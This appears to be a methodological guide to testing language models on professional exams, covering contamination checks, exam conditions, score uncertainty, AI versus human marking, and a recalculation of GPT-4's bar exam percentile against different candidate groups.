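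Ul Haq and Cabot ran a larger test of this kind in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026). They gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, with 1,171 questions in all and a pass mark of 65 percent. The board publishes the samples with their answers, so the models could easily have trained on them.

Only GPT-5 (the August 7, 2025 version) and Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30. For each model, Ul Haq and Cabot took questions it had answered correctly and changed them in six ways, producing 515 altered questions per model. A certified tester checked that the meaning had not changed. GPT-5 answered 482 correctly (93.6 percent) and Gemini 471 (91.5 percent).

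| Change | GPT-5 errors | Gemini errors |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| Add one neutral sentence | 4 | 7 |
| Add several neutral sentences | 5 | 8 |
| Reorder the options | 4 | 5 |
| Add irrelevant options | 5 | 7 |
| Replace all options and add "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

(Gemini's errors add up to 43, one fewer than its total score implies.)

These percentages are not exam scores, because the study altered only questions that the models had got right. The starting score was therefore 100 percent and could only fall. Some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Ul Haq and Cabot would have had to ask the unchanged questions again to separate these effects from the effect of the changes.

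The high scores suggest that the model is robust to these changes, but they are weaker evidence that it had not memorised the questions. In one example, the study changed "statements" to "claims" in a question about mobile phones, which is probably too small a change to stop a model from using a memorised answer. Reordering the options can detect a model that has memorised only the letter of the correct answer, but not one that has memorised its text.

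The last change has the opposite weakness. It removes the correct option, so the model has to reject every option, which is a different task from the original. A wrong answer may mean that the model tends to avoid "none of the above", or that it has not understood the question. Such effects can be large. In the Polish study, Lasik and colleagues removed correct options, required models to find every true statement, or left out the options entirely. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3 percent on the original questions and 47.0 percent on the altered ones, even though the team found little evidence of contamination. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved on the Polish questions because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct".

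The best alteration for detecting memorization changes the correct answer without making the question harder. For example, an evaluator could change the dismissal date in an employment law question so that the claim was filed too late, then check whether the model still gives the published answer. A subject expert has to write the new answer key, and ideally a few people should answer both versions to confirm that they are equally hard.

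### The March 2026 audit

Reddy M and Karmakar applied three kinds of check to the MMLU benchmark. They tested six models that were already well behind the leading ones.

The first experiment applied the web search with runs of eight words to 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The rule flagged 13.8 percent of them. The rate was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 18.1 percent, and lowest in the humanities, at 10.3 percent. Philosophy reached 66.7 percent, but that is only six of nine questions.

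For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions twice, once by paraphrasing them and once by describing people or things without naming them. The third experiment used the original 513 questions in two tests. In one test, the models saw a question with one wrong option hidden and had to write that option. In the other, they had to supply a word missing from the question. Reddy M and Karmakar flagged a question if the model recovered at least half the words of the option or the exact missing word.

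| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect | Flagged in third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 72.5% |

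Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that contamination is pervasive and that a substantial part of MMLU performance comes from recognising memorised content. Their first experiment shows that many of the questions are easy to find online, but the other two are less convincing.

An indirect description adds a reasoning step, so accuracy could fall even if the models had not memorised the original questions. No people answered the new versions, so it is unclear how much harder they were. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the models tested, and its score on them rose by 8.9 points. The size of the drop on indirect questions is also uncertain. It averages 7.0 points when calculated by model but 11.5 when calculated by subject, although both figures come from the same answers and should be nearly equal.

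The largest drops were in professional law and moral scenarios, at 19.8 points each. Reddy M and Karmakar connect these drops with high contamination in the first experiment, but the high rates they cite are for accounting, philosophy and moral disputes. Neither professional law nor moral scenarios is among the 15 subjects with the highest contamination.

The 72.5 percent figure is the most likely to mislead. The audit compares it with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word, but language models are very good at predicting a missing word from its context, even in a sentence they have never seen. A missing wrong option can be predictable too, as when the other three are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II". The same test on newly written questions would have shown how many a model can fill in without having seen them.

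DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a technical fault. It never recovered a missing word exactly and scored 29.2 percent on the original questions, where guessing would give 25 percent. Reddy M and Karmakar propose that it stores the benchmark's concepts but not the exact wording. A simpler possibility is that the scoring program failed to find the final answer in the model's long output, which would also explain why so much of that output overlapped with the hidden options.

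### Comparing exams from before and after the cutoff

The most direct test is whether a model does worse on questions that appeared after its training data ended. GPT-4's data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that it had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In their own tests, it regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title and no internet access.

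A collapse in performance within one week is hard to explain by a change in the problems' difficulty. OpenAI used recent problems for its published Codeforces result, so that score was poor and not inflated by contamination. Narayanan and Kapoor could not run the same test on the other exams because they knew of no clean way to separate those questions by date.

Later comparisons on exams have found much smaller differences. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' scores on the 2019 to 2024 papers of JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam, with their scores on the May 2025 paper. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the new paper, o3 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower, while open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher. The new paper therefore does not seem to have been harder for every model, and the leading models may have answered some of the old questions from memory.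 But only 190 questions came from the new paper, so the sampling error for a model that gets 80 percent of them right is nearly six points either way.

Very recent models can be tested on even fewer new questions. In *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of occupational knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after their training cutoff as on earlier ones. Only three such questions were available for GPT-5.4, so its score could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

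Differences in exam difficulty can also hide contamination or look like it. Models did worse on the Iranian exams from 2020 and 2021 than on those from other years. *PersianMedQA* attributes this to harder exams during the pandemic, when candidates had more time to study. If those had been the first exams after a model's training cutoff, the drop would have looked like evidence that the model had memorised earlier exams.

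Human results can help show whether a model scores lower on a new exam because it had seen the old questions or because the new ones are harder. Suppose a model's score falls from 85 percent on the old exam to 80 percent on the new one, while the candidates' average falls from 62 to 58. If the two groups of candidates were equally able, the new exam was about four points harder for people, so prior exposure might explain only about one point of the model's drop. This correction is rough because the new questions may not be harder for a model by the same amount as for people.

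### Estimating the effect on a score

The effect of contamination depends on how many questions the model had seen and how much better it did on them. If it had seen a share *s* of the questions, answered those with accuracy *a* and answered the rest with accuracy *b*, its reported score is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

and this overstates its score on unseen questions by

*s*(*a* − *b*)

Suppose a model had seen 20 percent of the questions and got 95 percent of them right, compared with 75 percent of the others. Its reported score would be 19 + 60 = 79 percent, which is four points too high. If the pass mark were 78 percent, the model would pass when it should have failed.

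Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 5.4 points to accuracy in science and mathematics. They calculated this gain by multiplying the accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it. By the same formula as above, with 18.1 percent of the questions flagged, a gain of 5.4 points would require models to do about 30 points better on flagged questions than on others. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured an average gap of 7.4 points. If the best model in their study had seen exactly the 26.8 percent of questions it could reconstruct, and had this average gap, its score would be about two points too high.

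The calculation can overstate the effect of prior exposure, because the questions the model had seen may be easier than the rest. If human candidates average 80 percent on the seen questions and 70 percent on the others, difficulty could account for about half of the 20-point gap in the first example, and the estimated overstatement of the model's score would fall from four points to about two. Evaluators can check this if they know what percentage of candidates answered each question correctly.

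The other error is to treat every unflagged question as unseen. Suppose the model had seen 40 percent of the questions, but the check flagged only half of those. With the same accuracies, the reported score is 83 percent. The model has seen a quarter of the unflagged questions, so it scores 80 percent on the unflagged set. The evaluator would report that contamination added three points, when it added eight.

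### Testing on a fresh exam

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an evaluator can be certain of avoiding contamination only by creating a fresh exam for every test or keeping the questions entirely private. Private questions are hard to reuse because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers to test the model. Exam bodies already produce fresh papers, so the evaluator only has to be ready when one appears. The Spanish exams of January 2026, for instance, were fresh for any model whose training data ended in 2025.

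The evaluator should choose the models and write the instructions before the exam is held, then run the test as soon as the questions are available, because waiting gives the developer time to update the model. A model's release date is not enough to show whether it could have seen the questions, since a model released in June may have a training cutoff in January or may have received further training in May. If the developer gives no cutoff that covers all stages of training, the safest choice is a model that was public before the exam.

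Search and any other tool that can reach the internet have to be off, and the evaluator should keep the full record of each run to prove it. The record should also include the exact version of the model. Nananukul and Kejriwal saved the model identifier, settings and time of every request because providers update their models without notice. In the software-testing study, the dated version of GPT-5 passed all 30 exams, while the version listed as "GPT-5" passed 29. It failed the gambling-industry exam, averaging 64.2 percent over three runs, just below the pass mark. Ordinary variation between runs could account for the difference, but nobody could investigate it without knowing the version and the number of runs.

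A new exam can contain old questions, because exam bodies repeat some on purpose to equate scores between sittings, and examiners adapt others by changing details such as a patient's age or a sum of money. If 20 of 100 questions on a new exam are repeats that the model has seen, the calculation above still applies.

The evaluator can ask the exam body which questions it has used before, or search past papers with a method that still finds questions after small changes. It is best to report the model's score with and without exact repeats, and to remove them from the human results as well, which again requires item facilities. Near-duplicates are harder to decide on. Candidates who practised on past papers had the same help, so keeping these questions is fair if the claim is about how the model would have ranked in that sitting, but they should be removed if the claim is about how well it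 handles unfamiliar problems.

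## Giving the model the exam and marking its answers

Candidates sit an exam once, in a fixed time and under the exam body's rules. The evaluator has to decide which of those rules to apply to the model. Copying the candidates' conditions helps show where the model would have placed among them. Someone who plans to use the model usually wants to know what it can do at its best, which may require different settings.

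| Condition | Matched to the candidates | Set to suit the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | Closed book: what the model knows unaided | Laws or guidelines supplied: how well it finds and applies them |
| Time | Official limit: how the system would have done on the day | No limit: what it can do when speed doesn't matter |
| Tools | Only what candidates may use: the model's own skill | Calculator or code: what a user with those tools would get |
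| Attempts | One run: how a single sitting might go | Average of many runs: the score to expect |
| Language | Original: performance on the candidates' paper | Translation: knowledge, with less effect from weak command of the language |
| Images | Every item: performance on the whole paper | Text items only: knowledge that doesn't depend on reading images |
| Instructions | The candidates' own: performance without coaching | Wording tuned on old papers: what a practised user would get |
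| Blanks | Allowed, with the official penalty: marks | An answer to every item: accuracy, including lucky guesses |

An evaluator can mix the columns, but each departure from the candidates' conditions weakens a claim about rank.

### Books, time and tools

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models for the 2025 exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. They copied the candidates' conditions unusually closely. The team did not see the 50 multiple-choice questions in advance, had the same hour as the candidates, and handed in one set of answers per model. But they let the models search a database of laws, commentary and past rulings. They later tried other settings on the same questions.

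| Setting | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Simple search, using the question | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Simple search, using the question and options | 84% | 54% | 78% |
| Advanced search (submitted) | 74% | 40% | 70% |

Claude scored 40 percent because of the time limit. The advanced search needed many requests for each question, and Anthropic limits how fast a customer can send them, so the team could submit only 30 answers, of which 20 were correct. The same model would have scored better with a higher request limit. 40 percent is the right figure for how this system would have done in the actual exam, but 20 out of 30 is a better measure of Claude's grasp of procurement law, provided the unanswered questions were no harder.

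The examiners were unimpressed by the scores and speculated that a person with the full text of the law would have answered every question correctly. By that standard, GPT-4.1's 74 percent with the law available is a weaker result than its 72 percent without it.

The closest equivalent to a candidate's thinking time is a model's reasoning budget, the amount of text it may write to itself before it answers. When Hong and colleagues raised this budget for two models on KMMLU-Pro, overall scores rose, but scores on the judicial scrivener and herb pharmacist exams barely improved. Extra reasoning helped many models more in accountancy, where questions need calculation.

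Budgets can also differ between models by accident. In the Polish closed-book test, GPT-4.1 and Claude could write only ten tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for an answer letter and little else. Bielik was allowed 1,000 because it kept explaining its answers. The extra tokens may have helped Bielik tie with Claude.

### Language and instructions

Hong and colleagues gave their Korean questions to models with instructions in Korean. Some reasoning models did worse that way, so they tried those models with English instructions too and reported whichever language gave the higher average across their two benchmarks. The questions themselves stayed in Korean. These are some of the KMMLU-Pro scores:

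| Model | English instructions | Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 63.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.1% | 28.7% |

Switching between Korean and English instructions changed the score by less than 1.3 points for seven of the 11 models with reported English results. The two Llama models' scores fell by far the most with Korean instructions. Their responses did not follow the requested answer format and ended with an English phrase, so the scoring program may have missed some correct answers. If so, Scout's Korean score understates its ability to answer questions on Korean law and medicine, and its English score is the fairer measure of capability. The Korean score still matches the candidates' conditions more closely, and it would be useful to a Korean company that planned to write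 its instructions in Korean.

Even small changes in wording within one language can change whether a model answers a question correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated runs of one question with runs of equivalent wordings. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent when it changed. An evaluator who repeats one wording 100 times will therefore underestimate how much the score depends on phrasing.

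The safest procedure is to tune the instructions on old papers, fix them, and then run the new exam.

### With and without the images

Ito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan*, tested four models on the February 2025 exam. They scored each model on all 200 items and again on the 173 that did not require reading an image. Subtracting the second number of correct answers from the first gives the score on the 27 image items.

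| Model | All 200 items | 173 items without images | 27 items with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 20 correct |
| o4-mini-high | 86.0% | 88.4% | 19 correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 89.6% | 11 correct |
| o4-mini | 82.5% | 86.7% | 15 correct |

o3's 90.0 percent is the figure to set beside the candidates' totals, because they answered all 200 items. The 92.5 percent is evidence about its knowledge of the subject apart from images, and comparing it with people requires their results on the same 173 items. Reporting only the second figure would have hidden Gemini's main weakness. It ranks second without the images and third with them, and it read fewer than half the images correctly, which matters in a profession that produces images for a living.

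The 95 percent confidence intervals for o3 are 85.1 to 93.4 percent on the full paper and 87.6 to 95.6 percent on the shorter one. The comparison between models on images is rough because there are only 27 image items. Testing conditions also differed slightly, since the OpenAI models received 50 questions at a time and Gemini received them one at a time.

Hong and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions where they could. This is reasonable for a circuit diagram but less so for an X-ray, because a description such as "a fracture near the wrist" already contains the interpretation that the question tests.

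### What a blank means

On an exam that penalizes wrong answers, the evaluator should tell the model about the penalty and allow it to leave questions blank. But a blank may not mean that the model chose to abstain. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, the best human solver left a line empty when no answer seemed good enough, whereas models left lines empty because they ran out of tokens, mostly while reconsidering the same few answers.

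Some exams, such as India's civil-service exam, deduct marks for wrong answers. On these exams, a model that runs out of tokens on a question it would have got wrong avoids the penalty by accident. The evaluator can distinguish these cases from deliberate skips by asking the model to write "no answer" when it skips a question, and by counting cut-off responses separately.

### One paper and the whole subject

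Suppose a model answers 96 of 150 questions correctly, or 64 percent, and the pass mark is 60 percent. It passed this paper by six questions. Whether it knows enough to pass other papers on the same subject is less certain, because the examiners could have chosen 150 different questions. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.64 × 0.36/150) = 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 56.3 to 71.7 percent, and includes the pass mark. If 64 percent is the model's true level across the subject, it would still fail about 13 percent of papers of this length.

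Uncertainty about this one paper comes instead from the chance that the model will answer differently if it takes the paper again. Suppose it always gets 80 of the questions right and 38 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 32. Its expected score is again 96. Over many runs of the same paper, its score would have a standard deviation of only 1.9 percentage points, and it would fail about one run in 100.

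Repeating the exam removes the second kind of uncertainty but barely reduces the first. In this example, averaging over unlimited runs reduces the standard error for the whole subject from 3.9 to 3.4 points. Using more exam papers would reduce it much further. The narrower uncertainty is enough for a claim that the model "would have passed the 2025 exam". The wider one applies if the claim is that the model "knows the law to the standard of a licensed lawyer", which is also open to doubts that a standard error doesn't measure.

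Human candidates also get lucky or unlucky with the questions, and exam bodies still license those who pass. So an evaluator can fairly report a model's narrow pass as a pass, but not as evidence that the model would pass reliably with different questions.

### The best of several runs

Reporting a model's best run inflates its score. With the 32 uncertain questions above, the best of five runs would average about 66 percent instead of 64, and the best of ten about 67.

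The effect is larger on the question of passing. Take a weaker model that always gets 72 questions right and has an even chance on the same 32. It expects 88 correct answers, two short of the pass mark, and passes 30 percent of the time. If it takes the exam five times, the chance that at least one run passes is

1 − 0.70⁵ = 0.83

so a model that usually fails can very probably produce a pass for the press release. Candidates who fail can try again too, but they have to sit a new paper.

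Trying several settings and reporting the best has the same effect. Karp and colleagues chose their advanced search before the exam because it had done best on 249 older questions, where GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 percent with it. On the exam itself, the advanced search scored 74 percent, and a simpler search they tried later scored 84. If they had picked the setting after seeing the results, they would have reported the 84. Only the 74 came from a choice made before the exam, which is when a candidate has to choose. The gap is five questions out of 50, so the simpler search may not be better.

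An average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tested how consistently 18 models answer easy questions. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every repeat and every variant in a group right, these five scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. About three-quarters of the wrong answers across the study came from questions that depend on vision.

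Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong, so failures on ordinary easy questions are presumably rarer. Still, the study is a good reason to report both a model's average exam score and the share of questions it gets right every time, though a hospital might care more about the second.

### Marking written answers

A multiple-choice answer needs only a key, but somebody has to judge an essay. Four precautions make that judgement comparable with the one candidates received:

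- The markers use the official rubric, the exam body's rules for awarding marks.
- They have training and experience in marking this exam.
- Before they start, they all mark the same few calibration scripts and discuss their differences.
- The model's answers sit among human answers, and the markers don't know which are which.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, took three of these four precautions. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three new essay questions, so no model could have seen them. Forty-two people preparing for the bar exam answered by hand in three hours without electronic aids. Eight models answered once each, without search or other tools, and were told to write like a student. The team put the models' answers into the same booklets, shuffled all 50 sets, and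 did not tell the examiners that any came from a machine.

Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one mark below the best human. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. With the conventional pass mark of 15, three of the eight models passed, compared with 15 of the 42 people. (The study's text gives the number of models that passed as two, but its scores show three.) The models averaged 13.1 and the people 12.0, a small difference given how much both groups varied.

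This is good evidence that, in early 2026, the best of these models could write essays as well as strong candidates. It is not the same as passing the Thai bar exam, which has four sessions of ten questions each.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues omitted one precaution, calibration, because Thai examiners do not calibrate before each session and the study set out to measure how far they disagree. All three examiners marked the same 15 answers and gave similar marks to most of them. They disagreed widely on three answers that reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority without citing the section of the code that decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

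Both readings fit the rubric. It awards up to 1 mark for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but has no rule for answers that omit the decisive citation. One of the more generous examiners gave GPT-5.4 Pro a 7 on this question, which counts towards its total of 16. If that answer also lacked the citation, the strict examiner would have reduced the total to about 10, and the model would have failed.

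The study limited the effect of this disagreement by having one examiner mark all 50 answers to a given question, so a strict examiner was equally strict with people and models. This protects the ranking more than the pass or fail results. A calibration round before marking began would have revealed the disagreement, and the examiners could have agreed on a rule. An evaluator who compares new markers' scores with old official ones should also mix in some officially marked scripts, to check that the new markers are no harsher than the old ones.

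Law professors at the University of Maryland set their standard another way, by grading a model's final exams on the same curve as their students'. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that OpenAI's o3 got grades from A+ to B, and that GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better a year later. These are university exams, and a model that already has an A+ cannot get a higher grade.

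In the Polish study, the official committee marked the written part, in which candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from a set of facts. None of the three models passed. Their drafts cited the wrong provisions and contained invented material and weak arguments, even though the team had built a system around the models that extracted the facts, calculated the deadlines and inserted standard sentences. The committee marked the drafts after the real candidates had finished, and the team had streamed the exercise to staff, so the markers probably knew that the drafts were machine-written. That could have made them harsher, although a human candidate who invented law would presumably fail too. The models date from 2025, and the Thai essays suggest that later models write better legal answers.

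### Letting another model do the marking

Expert markers are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second model do the marking. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, has GPT-5.1 score each essay by the share of the official answer's key points that it covers. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same essays very similar scores, which shows that the result does not depend much on the choice of AI marker. However, both models could still mark differently from the examiners.

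*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) is the largest recent comparison with human markers, and its results are encouraging. It used 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The study measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical marks, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

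| Subject | Best AI marker with each examiner | The two examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other. If one examiner gives an essay 17 and the other gives it 23, a model that gives it 20 is three marks from each of them, while they are six apart. The model can do this without understanding the essay better than they do, as long as it avoids the individual quirks that pull each examiner away from the middle.

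Several things limit how far these results apply to professional exams. The answers came from pupils and were mostly short. The English result is based on eight questions. Choosing the best model in each subject after seeing the scores slightly overstates the models' performance. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, and the data came from the company's mock exams. Some models marked essays more harshly than the examiners did, which could turn a narrow pass into a fail even if the ranking of the essays stayed the same.

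In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark physics work from Durham University and elsewhere. The models ranked answers to structured questions much as human markers did, but on 55 university scripts of five essays each, their rankings had almost no relation to the human ones.

Showing the models sample essays with their marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the essays. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who awards those marks in reverse order gets the right average and spread but ranks the worst essay first, an error that an evaluator who checks only the average would miss.

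The two studies' results may differ because the GCSE answers covered the full range of ability, which makes them easier to rank, and came with a detailed mark scheme. Human markers also disagreed with each other about the Durham essays, which limits how closely any marker can match their marks. Bar exam essays could fall anywhere between these cases, so the evaluator has to test the AI marker on the exam in question.

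The Thai study did so with 26 AI markers. On the three disputed answers, 22 sided with the two generous examiners or came close, three landed in between, and none consistently followed the strict one. Their agreement makes the marking look more settled than it is. Choosing the AI marker that agrees best with a panel's average has the same effect, because it tends to eliminate any marker that shares the minority view. Some of the smaller models had more obvious faults. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

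In the Polish study, GPT-4o marked the drafts using eight criteria taken from the committee's documents, and its marks often differed from the committee's. Official criteria therefore help but are not enough on their own. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the particular question is the most effective way to bring AI marks and human marks closer together. It also warns that no AI marker using a rubric is yet robust to manipulation, such as an answer tailored to what the marker rewards.

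An evaluator can test an AI marker with little effort before trusting it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) starts by having the marker grade a blank answer sheet, which should get zero, and the official answers, which should get full marks. It also lists known biases towards longer answers and towards answers from the marker's own family of models, so a Claude model should not be the only marker of Claude's essays.

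The next test is to have the AI mark real scripts that already have official marks. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this for the Brazilian bar exam, using handwritten answers that candidates had shared on a preparation website. Those candidates had all passed, so the study could not test whether the AI marker recognises a failing answer. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), which covers selection for a Physics Olympiad team, the researchers first erased the human marks and comments from the scripts, since a model that can see a mark may copy it. They also clarified the marking instructions after looking at where AI and human scores differed. Anyone who does that needs a second set of scripts to check whether the marker has improved.

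Even a well-tested AI marker is best used only to compare models or to mark exams where the score is far from the pass mark. When one or two marks decide whether the model passed, trained examiners should mark the answers, and the evaluator should publish each examiner's marks as well as the average.

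## Worked example: GPT-4's bar exam score against four groups of candidates

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which it said was around the top 10 percent of test-takers. The rank depends heavily on the reference group, since the same score is near the 90th percentile in one group of candidates and near the 45th in another.

### The exam and the test

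The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts. Law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito gave all three to GPT-4, together with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. These are the scores that Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, report:

| Part | Questions | Time | Maximum points | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
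| Multiple choice | 200 | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Essays | 6 | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Performance tests (drafting a legal document from supplied materials) | 2 | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |
| Total | | 12 hours | 400 | 297 |

OpenAI's total of 298 includes one more multiple-choice point, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written parts. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, most commonly 270. States generally set no minimum for any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

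The multiple-choice questions came from an official practice exam of questions from earlier sittings, and the written questions came from the July 2022 exam. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the questions and found none, although its method could have missed reworded copies. Averaged over several runs, GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68 percent for people. It scored well above people in contracts (88 against 70 percent) but below them in torts (65 against 71) and constitutional law (69 against 72).

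Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the written questions one subquestion at a time because this produced more detailed answers, whereas candidates see all the subquestions together. Two of the researchers then marked the answers and gave both written parts an average of 4.2 out of 6.

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" seems to have converted these marks to points by simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent, and 70 percent of 200 is 140. The official exam instead scales written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. GPT-4's written score would then be close to the multiple-choice average if the average candidate also got 4.2, but well above it if the average candidate got 3.5. The 140 could therefore be too low or too high, even if every mark was right.

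### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it. OpenAI said it based the percentiles for most exams on official score distributions, but Martínez checked its listed sources and found no such distribution for the bar exam.

The 90th-percentile figure likely comes from a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the study by Katz and colleagues. The footnote said GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), this was the Illinois exam of February 2019. Illinois had its own bar exam until July 2019 and published charts that let people estimate where a Uniform Bar Exam score would rank. On the February chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

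Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. In February 2023, 62 percent of the state's first-time candidates passed, compared with 35 percent of the repeaters. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 points in February and 282 in July.

The two sittings still differ. The national average on the multiple-choice part was 131.2 in February 2026 and 140.7 in July, when about 76 percent of candidates were taking the exam for the first time (NCBE, 2026). NCBE equates the scores, so an easier July paper does not explain the gap.

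### The four comparisons

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* keeps OpenAI's score and changes only the reference group:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

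The February and July ranks come from the Illinois charts, while the other two are estimates. GPT-4 did well on multiple choice compared with all four groups, but its written score was below average for every group except the February candidates.

The claim that GPT-4 "beat 90 percent of test-takers" refers to a sitting dominated by people who had failed before. According to Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez favours a comparison with first-time candidates or, if the claim is about lawyers, with those who passed.

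### Calculating a percentile without a score distribution

No public source gives the scores of first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is defined by only its mean and standard deviation.

NCBE had reported a mean of 143.8 for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part. Since the written parts have about the same mean after scaling, the mean for the whole exam should be about 287.6. The reported percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 34. GPT-4's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is then

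(298 − 287.6)/34 = 0.31

On a normal curve, 62 percent of scores lie below this point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.

To compare GPT-4 only with those who passed, remove everyone below 270, the usual pass mark. That score is 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, and 30.2 percent of first-time candidates fall below it. The remaining 69.8 percent passed. GPT-4 outscored 62.0 − 30.2 = 31.8 percent of all first-time candidates who also passed, so its rank among those who passed is

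31.8/69.8 = 45.6 percent

This matches the 45th percentile in the paper's results section, but the abstract gives about the 48th. That figure probably comes from the paper's conversion table, which lists scores in steps of ten points and puts 300 at the 48th percentile. Two points on a 400-point exam make a difference of about three percentiles here because so many candidates score in this range.

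### How much the assumptions matter

The standard deviation is the least certain number in the calculation. Martínez estimated it from the share of first-time candidates who fail in New York, where the pass mark is 266. With a mean of 287.6, a standard deviation of 34 corresponds to about 26 percent failing. But this combines a national mean with New York's failure rate, so the estimate is wrong if New York's candidates are stronger or weaker than the national average.

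| Standard deviation | First-time candidates below 298 | First-time candidates below 270 | GPT-4's percentile among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 64.5% | 26.5% | 51.7 |
| 34 | 62.0% | 30.2% | 45.6 |
| 40 | 60.3% | 33.0% | 40.7 |

The rank among all first-time candidates barely moves, but the rank among those who passed changes by 11 percentiles.

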